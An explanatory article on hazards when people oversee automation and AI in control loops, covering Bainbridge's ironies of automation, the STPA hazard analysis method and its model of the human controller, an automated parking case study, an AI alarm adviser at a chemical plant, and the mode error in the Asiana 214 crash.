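# Human-automation interaction hazards in AI-enabled control loops

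## What does a person do in a control loop that includes AI?

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people work with machines that sense, decide or act on their own. The field developed around cockpits, power stations and chemical plants, where engineers automated the routine work and kept a person to handle everything else. Engineers now add artificial intelligence (AI) to some of these places, and AI also drives cars, reads medical scans and writes software. In most of these settings, designers still rely on a person to notice and correct the machine's mistakes, and hazards arise when that person cannot do so. Safety engineers define a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss, such as a death or a toxic release, if the surrounding conditions are bad enough.

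### The control loop

An operator at a chemical plant uses cooling water to keep a heat-producing reaction within its temperature range. She opens the cooling valve from her console, reads the temperature on a screen, and adjusts the valve again. In this control loop, a controller (the operator) takes a control action (moving the valve) on a process (the reaction), receives feedback (the temperature reading), and acts again.

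The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to the hazard analysis method STPA, adds one more element, the process model, which is what the controller believes about the state of the process, how it behaves and what surrounds it. A person's process model is also called a mental model. The operator acts on her beliefs about the vessel, and the feedback only helps keep those beliefs true.

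Leveson and Thomas describe a 2012 landing in Moscow that went wrong because the software and the pilots both had incorrect process models. A Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not trip. The software treated the aircraft as still airborne and kept the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after touchdown, from deploying. The pilots assumed that the reversers would open as usual and called for high engine power. The aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment. Leveson and Thomas emphasize that no component had failed.

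Control loops can also be nested. In the nuclear plant that Bye (2026) describes in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, simple algorithms hold the level of a tank, a safety system around them shuts the plant down in an emergency, and the control room crew close the outermost loop. Bye counts as part of the loop whatever directly influences the state of the plant in real time, so an engineer who uses AI to search old incident reports is outside it. If the search results are fed to the crew as live advice, the AI becomes part of the loop, and Bye would hold it to the stricter rules that apply there.

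A disturbance can set off far more alarms than anyone can read, so an AI in the control room may process them and suggest a probable cause to the operator. Suppose the cooling valve sticks shut and the temperature alarm sounds, but the AI diagnoses a faulty sensor. The AI is on the feedback side of the loop, between the instruments and the operator, and doesn't act on the plant directly. Its error instead makes the operator's process model wrong, so she believes the vessel is cool and leaves it alone.

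When the same AI has authority to move the valve, it is both a controller of the plant and a process that the operator controls, which is how Leveson and Thomas treat the automation in an aircraft. The operator then needs two process models, one of the vessel and one of the AI. Leveson and Thomas also warn against assuming from a diagram of this loop that the AI will obey. An arrow from the operator to the AI means only that the designers provided a way to send a command. It does not show that she will send it in time, yet much talk about "human oversight" relies on the arrow alone.

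Real control rooms are moving towards this arrangement. At CERN's ALICE particle-physics experiment, shift workers keep watch round the clock, mostly through summary displays, while separate expert teams maintain the underlying logic. Automatic interlocks deal with most problems, but many still need a person to diagnose them, and a team there has proposed an AI assistant for this work (*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup*, 2025). *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a simulated formaldehyde plant to study 92 participants in four groups of 23. One group worked without any alarm rationalization (the pruning of alarms to those that call for a response), and the best-supported group had an AI advising it. The participants came mostly from a master's course in chemical engineering and were 25 years old on average, so they resemble newly hired operators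 more than veterans.

### Four roles

What the operator has to know, and how quickly, depends on what the AI does without her.

In decision support, the AI advises and the operator decides. If the AI suggests a faulty sensor, she must know the vessel well enough to think of other causes, and she must check something independent of that sensor, such as the flow of cooling water. The time she has depends on the process, and may be some minutes for a slow rise in temperature. Checking can take more effort than the advice is worth. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

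Under supervisory control, the AI operates the valve, and the operator monitors the AI and intervenes when she has to. She needs to know what target the AI is holding, what correct behaviour looks like at this stage of the batch, and how to stop the AI. She may do nothing for hours and then have only a minute to intervene.

The operator takes over when the AI stops working or she switches it off. She must then run the vessel by hand, which requires practised skill and an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge judges whether she has enough time by how fast the failure develops. If the process can be left for several minutes while the operator thinks, manual shutdown is workable. When the failure develops faster, a trained response can give her time, provided that she practises it often on a realistic simulator. For a failure that develops within a few seconds and without warning, as can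 happen in a pressurised-water reactor, Bainbridge accepts only a reliable automatic response. If no such response is available and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thinks the plant should not be built.

When a person approves single actions, the AI proposes one step, such as opening a bypass valve, and waits for a yes or no. Software agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, often work this way, asking before they delete a file or run a command. This looks like the lightest of the four jobs, but the approver has to know what the step will do in the system's present state and whether anyone can undo it. She usually has less context than in decision support, since the AI gives her a proposed action to accept or reject. She may face dozens of these requests in a shift and, in practice, spend a few seconds on each.

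One person can fill all four roles in an afternoon. For example, an operator might evaluate a diagnosis at two o'clock and be running the vessel by hand at three.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge argues from earlier studies, mostly of industrial plants and flight decks, and reports no experiment of her own. People who study automation still start from her paper. She observes that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. The designers then leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate, so the job becomes an arbitrary collection of hard tasks.

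Meanwhile, her ability to do them fades. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching the automation may now control the plant like a novice. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Yet the operator takes over when something has already gone wrong, and then needs more skill than usual and a lighter load. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

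The operator also needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to form. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has been idly monitoring doesn't have that time when a sudden alarm calls her to act.

People cannot monitor automation in the way designers usually ask them to. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Engineers therefore install alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms are not working. Requiring the operator to keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the company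 bought the automatic system because it decides better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check its decisions. At best, she can judge whether the results look acceptable.

This also applies to the alarm AI. If it names the right cause every day for two years, the operator will have had no practice at diagnosis in that time when the AI is wrong and the plant needs her to find the cause. Bainbridge anticipated this for advice systems as well as for automatic control. She argued that a person who follows advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the sequence independently, and gets no practice in thinking. This leads to Bainbridge's last irony, that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may need the greatest spending on operator training.

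Four decades of accidents have largely supported her argument. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a study of large airlines that counted 26 accidents from 1972 to 2013 in which the crew had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing and operating it correctly. The count shows that this difficulty recurs even among highly trained people, but it cannot show that automation made flying more dangerous overall, because it omits the accidents that automation prevented. Endsley generalises the difficulty as the "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to know what matters and to be able to take over.

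Remedies are harder to find. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is not feasible. Bye proposes what he calls a wild idea, that an AI might mix good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert. Bainbridge had considered a version of this in 1983 and thought it a mistake, because operators who saw the computer fail more often would stop trusting it.

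Designers can choose which parts of the work to automate and how far. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision, and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic independently of the others. Decisions have a ten-level scale. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, at the fifth it acts if the person approves, at the sixth it acts unless the person vetoes in time, and at the tenth it acts without regard to the person. Designers should first consider how a given level would affect the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be. The alarm AI in the example automates analysis to a high degree but does not automate action.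 Researchers have since debated how well such models predict what operators do in complex plants, because much of the evidence comes from constrained laboratory tasks.

### Coded and learned automation

The 2000 scheme applies equally to systems that follow written rules and systems trained on data, but the two differ in ways that matter to the person in the loop.

Engineers write a conventional controller line by line. A PID controller, the standard kind in industry, uses a formula to set a valve based on the difference between the measured and desired values. Anyone with the training can read the formula and test it against its specification. A learned system is trained on examples, and no document states in full what it will do. Endsley points out that even its developers often do not know which features of a situation it responds to. A rule-based alarm system has a list of the faults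 it can recognise, so the operator can learn which faults are not covered. With a learned system, the operator has to work out the gaps from experience, and Endsley reports that people often get them wrong.

The AI's behaviour can also change over time. Endsley is concerned with systems that keep learning in use, so that the operator's process model of the AI becomes outdated. This is less of a concern for the many models that stay fixed between releases, and Bye notes that engineers can, to a certain extent, validate machine-learning algorithms to give the same output for the same input. But a supplier can still update the model, or the plant can drift into conditions unlike the training data, without any sign on the operator's screen.

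Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but the text a large language model generates sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. In an interview for *Five AI paradoxes*, a feature from Norway's offshore safety regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, Endsley explains that invented facts in an otherwise well-functioning model are hard to handle because users cannot see where the information came from or whether errors are mixed in with correct facts. Making errors rarer would not by itself solve this because, according to her own conundrum, people pay less attention as errors become less frequent. Bye remarks that being right 94% of the time may be enough for some applications, whereas nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million.

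Bye nonetheless doubts that AI brings new kinds of human failure. He thinks the human's role towards the technology matters, not how engineers implemented it, and the conclusion he draws from this about human reliability methods remains in dispute. The general point has considerable merit. An operator who accepts a diagnosis of "faulty sensor" when the valve has stuck is in the same trouble whether the diagnosis came from a lookup table or a neural network. Endsley thinks that AI does add problems, but agrees that the old ones remain however engineers produce the behaviour. Findings about autopilots and alarm panels are therefore relevant to AI assistants.

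The argument is weak on remedies. The usual remedy for a wrong process model is to teach people the system's rules and limits, but nobody can state these in full for learned automation. Bye asks, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?" People have the same roles as with older automation and can fail in the same ways, but operators of learned systems have less knowledge of the system to rely on.

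Four hazards recur across these roles. Mode confusion is a wrong belief about which mode the automation is in or what that mode does, as when an operator thinks the AI is only advising while it is moving valves. In a failed handover, control passes to a person who does not yet understand the situation or lacks the skill or time to act. Automation bias is over-reliance on automated output, which leads people to follow wrong advice or miss problems the system did not flag. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention after a person has seen many alerts or approval requests that needed no action.

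## How does the hazard analysis method STPA treat a human controller?

Mode confusion, failed handovers, automation bias and alert fatigue all leave a person acting on a wrong or incomplete picture of what the machine is doing. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is meant to help engineers find such cases before they build a system by including the person in the analysis from the start. It assumes that parts which all work as designed can still cause an accident together, as the Tupolev's software and pilots did in Moscow. Engineers who use STPA begin by asking which of an operator's actions would be dangerous, in what circumstances, and why such an action might seem sensible to her at the time, rather than how often she makes mistakes.

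### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas divide the analysis into four steps, which the chemical plant operator and her cooling valve can illustrate.

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as injury to workers, and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the main hazard is that the vessel exceeds its safe temperature. A hazard has to describe the whole system, so Leveson and Thomas call it a common mistake to list "operator is distracted" as one. Distraction is only one possible cause of a hazard, and analysts who write down causes too early tend to overlook less obvious ones.

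In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, which commands they can give and what feedback they get.

In the third step, analysts ask how each control action in the diagram could lead to a hazard. The action may be missing when the system needs it, or harmful when the controller gives it. It may come too early, too late or out of order, or it may stop too soon or last too long. Analysts record each case they find as an unsafe control action, together with its context. For example, not opening the cooling valve is harmless for most of the day, so the unsafe control action is "the operator does not open the cooling valve when the vessel is overheating".

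In the fourth step, analysts write scenarios that explain how this could happen. Some explain why the operator would leave the valve shut, and others explain why it stays shut even though she has ordered it to open. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to work backwards from the unsafe control action, because they think it is hopeless to list everything that could go wrong in a complex system and then check whether each item matters.

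### The gap in the fourth step

When the controller is software, analysts can look for the reason for an unsafe action in its code or requirements, but a person has neither. In *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*, Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021) criticize the STPA handbook for giving analysts little guidance on how to model human perception and action. France had already made much the same criticism of the method itself in *Engineering for humans*, a 2017 MIT thesis.

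The complaint is slightly overstated, because the handbook has an appendix on the subject. Leveson and Thomas describe a human controller as having mental models of the environment, the automation, the controlled process and any other controllers. They also describe how a controller can form a false belief after giving a command. She tells the automation to do something and assumes that it has done so, although it may have blocked the command as unsafe. Engineers can check software for this error but cannot easily rule it out in a person. Other causes listed in the appendix include complacency and automation that behaves differently in a few special cases. Leveson and Thomas call the list far from exhaustive and recommend involving a human factors expert. The appendix gives the analyst many possible causes but no set procedure for finding the ones that matter in a particular design.

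Phillips and colleagues name Thornberry, Montes and France among those who tried to fill this gap. Thornberry drew on ecological psychology, which studies perception in terms of what a person's surroundings allow them to do, and added two categories of cause for a human controller's unsafe actions. One is flawed detection or interpretation of feedback. The other is "inappropriate affordance of action", where the design encourages the wrong action or hides the right one. Montes worked on the testing of new products in the US Air Force, compared STPA's results with those of the existing test-safety planning, and surveyed test professionals on STPA's usefulness.

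France's version, "Engineering for Humans", became the popular one. Phillips and colleagues think this is because it uses STPA's own terms and engineers can follow it without a background in psychology.

### France's model and its three questions

The model of the human controller has three parts: the process model, which is the person's beliefs, how she updates it, and how she chooses a control action. She uses new information to update her beliefs, then chooses what to do based on those beliefs and her goals.

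Analysts start from the unsafe action and work backward through the model. In the summary by Phillips and colleagues, France has them ask three questions, each with prompts: how the operator chose the action, what the operator knew or believed about the system, and how the operator came to know or believe it.

To explain the operator's choice, analysts consider her goals, whether these conflict with each other or with the designers' intentions, and which other actions were open to her. They also classify the decision using three categories that the engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. In skill-based behaviour, a person carries out a familiar action with little thought, and the action may not fit the situation. In rule-based behaviour, she applies a rule, so analysts ask which one. In knowledge-based behaviour, she works out what to do from her mental model, so a flaw in that model directly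 affects the action. Fatigue, workload and time pressure affect how well she can think through the consequences.

The prompts about the operator's beliefs follow the three parts of the process model. For state, analysts look for wrong beliefs about the current mode and what triggers mode changes. For behaviour, they imagine the operator asking "Why is it doing that?" or "What will it do next?" For the environment, they consider whether the situation is familiar to the operator and what she believes other people in the system are doing.

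The prompts about how the operator formed her beliefs concern attention. Analysts ask which information stands out most on the display, what she expects to see and therefore monitors, what she doesn't expect and therefore misses, and how much effort it takes her to get the information she needs. *Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) demonstrates the method on the stall of Air France flight 447.

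### Automated parking, worked through

The fullest public example is *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), from a joint General Motors and MIT project in which France and Thomas took part. It analyses a system that steers a car into a parking space and, in more advanced versions, also brakes, changes gear and accelerates. One of the unsafe control actions it lists is that the driver does not brake when the car is parking itself and the computer doesn't react to an obstacle.

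The driver's process model includes relevant beliefs about whether the parking system is on, whether the computer is reacting properly, and whether there is an obstacle in the car's path. Any of these beliefs can be wrong.

The driver may think that the system is on when it is off. Green and colleagues suggest looking for automatic mode changes, ignored commands and different phases of operation as sources of this error. In their example, the system has switched itself off and the driver either didn't notice the change or didn't understand what it meant. Thomas (2018), in *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions*, adds a version in which the driver briefly grabs the steering wheel and doesn't realise that this has turned the system off. The flaw doesn't fit the unsafe control action as first written, since a system that is off isn't parking the car. Green and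 colleagues later reword the action to cover any driver who fails to brake for an obstacle when the computer does not react appropriately, which includes cases where the computer has switched itself off.

The driver may know that the system is on but wrongly believe that the computer has detected the obstacle and will brake. This belief can come from past experience, from the car's behaviour in another mode, or from a misunderstanding of what the buyer paid for. Thomas quotes Volvo explaining that a safety system called City Safety was standard on its XC60, but pedestrian detection was a separate $3,000 package. A driver who knew that the car had City Safety could easily expect it to stop for a person. Thomas adds that even the full package would most likely not have helped in this case, because the driver accelerated.

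The driver may also wrongly think that there is no obstacle, or see it without realising that the car is going to hit it. Green and colleagues distinguish between a driver who believes that there is no pedestrian and one who knows that he doesn't know whether there is one. The second driver may look again, but the first has no reason to.

A driver may know that the system is on, that it hasn't reacted, and that there is an obstacle in the way, and still not brake. Green and colleagues offer several explanations. He may not know that the brake pedal works while the system is on. He may have decided to switch the system off instead, which takes longer, or he may still be waiting for the computer to act. Other goals could also affect his decision.

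Some of these explanations are wrong beliefs that the original list of variables left out. A driver who doesn't know that the pedal works is mistaken about how the car behaves, and a driver who is waiting for the computer has misjudged what it will do next. Whether an error counts as a bad belief or a bad choice therefore depends partly on how complete the analyst's list was. It still helps to look for both, because they call for different remedies. A clearer indicator light can help a driver who thinks the system is on when it is off, but not one who has read the light correctly and is reaching for the wrong button.

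Sometimes the best remedy is to make a driver's mistaken belief harmless rather than correct it. Thomas discusses a gear lever that returns to the same position after each use, a design that the US road safety regulator criticised for poor feedback. Drivers could get out without having put the car in park. Audi's A8 had a similar lever, but its software applied the parking brake when the driver got out, which kept the car from rolling even if the driver wrongly believed it was in park.

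### Counting unsafe actions across four designs

Green and colleagues repeated the analysis for four versions of the parking system, each automating more of the work than the last. The level numbers follow the engineering body SAE's scale of driving automation, and the letters distinguish two designs at the same level.

| Design | What the computer does | Driver's unsafe control actions | Computer's unsafe control actions | Total |
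|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Steers | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Level 2a | Steers and brakes | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| Level 2b | Steers, brakes, changes gear and accelerates | 38 | 28 | 66 |
| Level 3 | As 2b, and also detects and responds to obstacles | 44 | 28 | 72 |

The computer's count of unsafe actions rises as it gets more to do. The driver's count hardly changes and is highest at Level 3, where the computer handles every part of the manoeuvre. Of the driver's 44 unsafe actions at Level 3, 32 were already there at Level 2b and 12 are new. In this example, automation adds unsafe driver actions about as fast as it removes them, which fits Bainbridge's complaint about the job left over for the human.

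The table supports the claim that a designer cannot assume the driver's part of the safety problem shrinks as the computer's share of the work grows. It is not a ranking of danger, because the analysis does not estimate how often any unsafe action happens, and 44 unsafe actions are not worse than 42 if the extra ones are rare or minor. The numbers also depend on how finely the analysts divided the driver's actions, and they come from engineers reasoning about a design, without any drivers in cars. Since 60 of the 72 items at Level 3 carry over from Level 2b, a team that has analysed one version can reuse most of the work for the next.

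### An AI adviser in the same analysis

The same procedure works for the plant operator and her AI adviser, with some additions. In the earlier case of the cooling valve that sticks shut, the unsafe control action is that the operator does not start the backup cooling when the vessel is overheating and the AI has reported a temperature sensor fault to her.

An analyst who copied the parking example would list the state of the vessel, whether the AI is right, and perhaps whether the AI is only advising or also controls the valves. The list should also include the other beliefs about the AI that the operator uses to judge whether it is right. A driver can learn, at least in principle, that the parking system brakes for cars and not for pedestrians, but the operator of a learned system has no such list of rules to rely on.

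| What she has a belief about | A wrong belief | How she could come to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| The limits of the AI's competence | It can recognise a stuck valve | It has named the right cause for months, and its training data contained no stuck valves |
| The AI's version | It behaves like the one she trained with | The supplier updated the model overnight and the screen looks the same |
| The data the AI used | It has taken the present cooling flow into account | The flow sensor dropped out and the AI used the last stored value |

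None of this is unique to machine learning, and Leveson and Thomas describe flaws similar to two of these in aircraft. On some aircraft, new software can arrive over the internet without involving the pilot or even the airline's maintenance staff. A collision-avoidance device called TCAS assumes when it starts up that the aircraft is on the ground, so if pilots restart it in the air, it may start with wrong values. Learning adds the first row of the table, because engineers can write down what TCAS assumes at start-up but not everything that a neural network will fail to recognise.

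The analyst then asks why the operator might do nothing even if all her beliefs are correct. She may be sure the AI is wrong and still hold back because backup cooling ruins the batch and she expects her manager to ask why she went against the system. France's prompt about conflicting goals leads directly to this scenario. A written rule that an operator may always start backup cooling without giving a reason might fix the problem, whereas an indicator on the AI's screen would not.

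### When the AI also supplies the feedback

So far the operator can still see the instruments for herself. The situation changes when the AI decides which of them she sees.

When the valve sticks, an ordinary console might show a high-temperature alarm, a low-flow alarm, and a valve position that doesn't match the command. If an AI summarises the alarms, the operator may see only a one-line diagnosis of a probable temperature sensor failure, with the low-flow alarm two screens away.

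France's prompts on attention suggest that the operator won't monitor the flow. The diagnosis is the most prominent thing on the display, a single diagnosis gives her no reason to expect a problem with the cooling, and looking up the flow takes effort. The distinction that Green and colleagues drew for pedestrians applies here too. An operator who sees a gap on her display knows that she doesn't know the flow and may look it up, whereas one who reads a complete and confident sentence doesn't know that anything is missing.

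An operator who does decide to check the AI's recommendation may check the wrong thing. If she asks the AI for more detail, its answer rests on the same misreading of the same data, so it agrees with the recommendation and looks like confirmation. This is more harmful than a wrong recommendation alone, because it removes her means of catching the error.

The damage also builds up, as Bainbridge's argument about fading knowledge would suggest. Someone who has mostly read summaries has had less chance to learn that temperature and flow move together when a valve sticks, so she is less likely to recognise the pattern even when she sees both readings.

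Analysts can cover the AI's choice of what to display in STPA's third step by treating that choice as a control action of its own. The AI could leave out the low-flow alarm when the flow is low, show a false cause, show the right cause too late, or stop showing a warning before the problem is over. Each of these failures leads to a requirement that engineers can build in. For example, the AI may be allowed to group alarms but not to remove the cooling flow from the main screen, or it may be required to show which readings it used and how old they are.

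An unfiltered display is not a safe alternative, because an operator overwhelmed by alarms also ends up with a poor process model. Analysts can use STPA to identify which readings the filter must keep, but experiments are needed to determine whether operators do better overall with a filtered display than without one.

### A test at a Dutch port

Phillips and colleagues applied France's method to truck traffic at a busy port in the Netherlands, a problem that involved no AI. Trucks bring containers to the port's terminals. When a terminal closes because of high winds, an IT failure or lack of capacity, trucks queue outside it and block the way to the other terminals. The port's managers put up signs that send drivers to a holding area, but many drivers ignore the signs, and the road layout makes it impossible to force them to comply.

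Phillips and colleagues worked from port documents and from three two-hour interviews with two representatives of the port's management. They defined ten constraints, such as that drivers must not drive to a closed terminal, and found 92 unsafe control actions that could violate them. Using France's questions, they wrote more than 400 scenarios to explain these actions. For a driver who heads for a closed terminal, the scenarios include not noticing the signs, believing that the terminal is about to reopen, and remembering earlier times when drivers could queue outside. They designed 29 measures that they say would together help to avoid all the scenarios.

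This is decent evidence that the method produces a lot of material from little input, and that the material can lead to a manageable list of remedies. It is much weaker evidence that the material is right, because Phillips and colleagues had not yet interviewed the drivers. The beliefs in the scenarios are what two managers and three analysts thought drivers believed. Phillips and colleagues also don't report whether any of the remedies changed what drivers did.

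Phillips and colleagues object to France's model itself. In that model, as in the STPA diagram it comes from, a controller receives information, updates a model and selects an action. They argue that people don't control things by running an internal algorithm like this, and point out that France says so too. They prefer Flach and Voorhorst's 2020 account, in which thinking arises from the continuing exchange between a person and their surroundings, as people try something, see what it does, and adjust.

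In this account, France's three questions cannot be separated, because what a driver wants affects what he notices, and what he notices affects which actions seem possible. Phillips and colleagues replace them with one question: what is the person trying to achieve, how do they see the system, and what does it let them do? Applying this question to the closed terminal led them to suggest that some drivers go there to see for themselves whether it is open, and that the signs should make clear that the holding area is the fastest way into the terminal once it reopens.

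The second idea is good, but France's own prompt about conflicting goals could have led to it. Phillips and colleagues tried their questions on a single unsafe control action that they had already analysed once, so the comparison cannot show that the new version finds more. The first idea is harder to get from France's model, in which operators receive information but do not seek it out as real operators do. The plant operator who doubts her AI might open the cooling valve a little and watch whether the temperature falls. A design that makes this test quick and safe may help more than a better explanation on the screen.

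Thomas still gives a reason to keep the model of the human simple, which is that engineers struggle to understand a complicated one, just as operators struggle to understand complicated automation. If engineers can't use the model, they will leave the human out of the analysis. The port study doesn't show how much detail engineers can handle.

### No probabilities

By design, STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is. Leveson and Thomas argue that probabilities make sense only for random events, and that software and people do not behave randomly. They cite a manufacturer's calculation that the cells in an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries then malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

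The argument is convincing for a software design flaw, which is either there or not, but less convincing for people. A driver's decision to ignore a sign may not be random, but the port could still count how many trucks in a hundred drive past it. Without such figures, an analyst with 400 scenarios has trouble deciding which to deal with first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking each result by the losses it leads to, but then a weekly event and one that happens every thirty years rank equally if both could end in the same accident. Human reliability analysis tries to supply the missing figures but has its own difficulties.

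### Dependence on the analyst

The results also depend on who does the analysis. Harrington (2025) observes in the MIT thesis *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* that engineers often think they can spot human factors problems because they are human, but research has not supported this. Few engineers have any human factors training. According to Harrington, only 15 universities in the United States have an undergraduate human factors programme registered with the field's professional society. An analyst who has never heard of automation bias can answer all of France's prompts without considering it.

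Harrington's remedy is a set of scenario templates, based on human factors research, that analysts can fill in for their own system. The templates also extend France's work from operators to the managers and organisations above them. Harrington tried them on the US system for over-the-counter diagnostic tests. Such templates should help weak analysts do better, but they could also encourage people to stop once the template is full. For a similar reason, Leveson and Thomas warn against using their own list of causes as a checklist.

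It is hard to say how well STPA does compared with other methods. Leveson and Thomas state that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. But they are its leading advocates, and their handbook deliberately omits references. Much of the other work comes from the same group, as Leveson supervised both France's thesis and Harrington's. The port study comes from outside that group, but it didn't compare STPA with another method. FRAM would be an obvious method to compare it with, since it starts from the ordinary variation in people's work rather than from unsafe actions.

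### Recent extensions

Two recent MIT projects have applied STPA to people working with automation, one in a planned system and one in a system already in use. A 2025 thesis by Wataru Suzuki examined plans for semi-automatic trains on Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen line. In one of its scenarios, a spoken instruction contradicts a signal and the driver reacts late, although nothing has broken.

A September 2025 report, *System Safety for Health Information Technology*, examined the US Department of Veterans Affairs and its clinical decision support, the software that gives doctors advice and warnings. Thomas and three colleagues at MIT found seven recurring weaknesses, including feedback that nobody used or that came too late, and clinical rules that had no owner. These weaknesses are in a different kind of control loop from the operator's. If a warning is wrong and no one is responsible for the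 rule behind it, a doctor who notices the mistake has nobody to tell, and the next doctor gets the same warning.

A more basic problem is that an AI component may change after the analysis. Harel (2026) argues in *STPD* that STPA assumes engineers can identify most hazardous scenarios, and the constraints that prevent them, while designing the system. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so engineers cannot check them all, and AI components may change their behaviour in use. Harel proposes that engineers define a limited number of operating scenarios in advance and that the system keep checking, while it runs, whether all its parts are operating under the same scenario. If it can't tell which scenario applies, it should switch to a safe mode that allows only cautious actions.

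For the plant, this would mean an AI adviser that stops advising when conditions no longer resemble those engineers tested it for. The idea is attractive, but it is one author's proposal, and Harel admits that it makes the analysis considerably more complex. It also relies on the system to detect the change in conditions, and the operator of a learned system cannot assume that it will.

Harel also uses the scheme to reinterpret the famous "mode errors". In Harel's view, most of them happened because the designers never made the current scenario explicit, so neither the operator nor the machine could check that they were both using the same one.

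## Why do operators misjudge which mode a system is in?

Harel's explanation fits many mode errors, but operators sometimes misjudge what a machine will do even when it clearly displays its mode.

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to an input, or which target it controls towards. In some text editors, for instance, the same key types a letter in one mode and issues a command in another. A mode error happens when someone takes an action suited to one mode while the machine is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, treats this as a joint breakdown, because it takes both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine whose response depends on it.

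The number of modes matters too, as Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). A flexible system lets its supervisor choose the best mode for each situation, but she must then know more about how the system works and keep track of which mode is active and what the automation is doing in it. With Charles Billings, they later used the term "automation surprise" for moments when automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something she expected. The surprise may come long after the mode error, when there may be no time left to recover.

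Like the drivers in the automated parking analysis, an operator can be wrong about which mode is active or what that mode does. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, adds a third source of trouble, difficulty with prediction.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died and 49 were seriously injured, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

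*B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013* describes a crew that accepted an air traffic control instruction to maintain 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. They did not descend fast enough, so at that point the aircraft was well above the normal glidepath. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change speed, which takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. The crew had set 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they abandoned the landing, and the aircraft was already below it, so the autopilot began to climb.

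*B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, reports that the pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In response, the autothrottle, which manages engine power, changed to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. The pilot then pitched the nose down. Neither he, nor the pilot monitoring him, nor the observer in the cockpit noted the change.

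The aircraft descended through the correct glidepath at about 500 feet, the height by which Asiana's procedures required a stable approach. It was sinking at 1,200 feet a minute with the engines still at idle. At 90 feet, its speed had dropped to 110 knots. The monitoring pilot called out "speed" and added power, but too late to clear the seawall.

Each pilot has a flight director, a display aid that shows how to steer. When the autopilot and both flight directors are off at the same time, the autothrottle returns to a mode that controls speed. The crew apparently did not know that they could restore automatic speed control this way. The pilot flying asked for "flight director off", but the two were never off at the same moment. According to NTSB slides on the accident, some pilots switched both off and on again as an informal habit, and Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention the effect.

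The crew seem to have made both kinds of mistake. The cockpit display showed HOLD, and three pilots missed it. But reading it might not have prevented the accident. The airline argued that the crew reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft fast enough to land. The NTSB listed the crew's handling and monitoring first among the causes. It also found that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described the autothrottle and autopilot inadequately, which made a mode error more likely.

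According to GBH's *NTSB* (2014), Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have maintained speed even in HOLD. Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident, explains that pilots of older aircraft had to disengage the autothrottle to change power temporarily, and that HOLD removed this step by giving way when the pilot moved the levers. It is sensible for the autothrottle to give way then, but that doesn't mean it should keep doing so while the aircraft slows towards a stall.

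### Comparing the machine with the operator's model of it

*Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani and Heymann, 2002) presents a method for finding such traps on paper by comparing a machine model, a user model and the interface. The machine model lists every state of the machine and every event that moves it from one state to another. The user model lists the states and changes that the operator knows about from the manual and training. The interface links the two models by determining which of the machine's states the operator can tell apart.

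The analyst starts both models together and steps them through the same events. After each event there is a pair, the state the machine is in and the state the operator believes it is in, and the analyst checks every pair that can occur for three faults:

- In an error state, the operator believes that the machine is in one mode and it is in another.
- In a blocking state, the operator could trigger a change of mode but does not know it.
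- In an augmenting state, the operator believes that a change is available and the machine will not make it.

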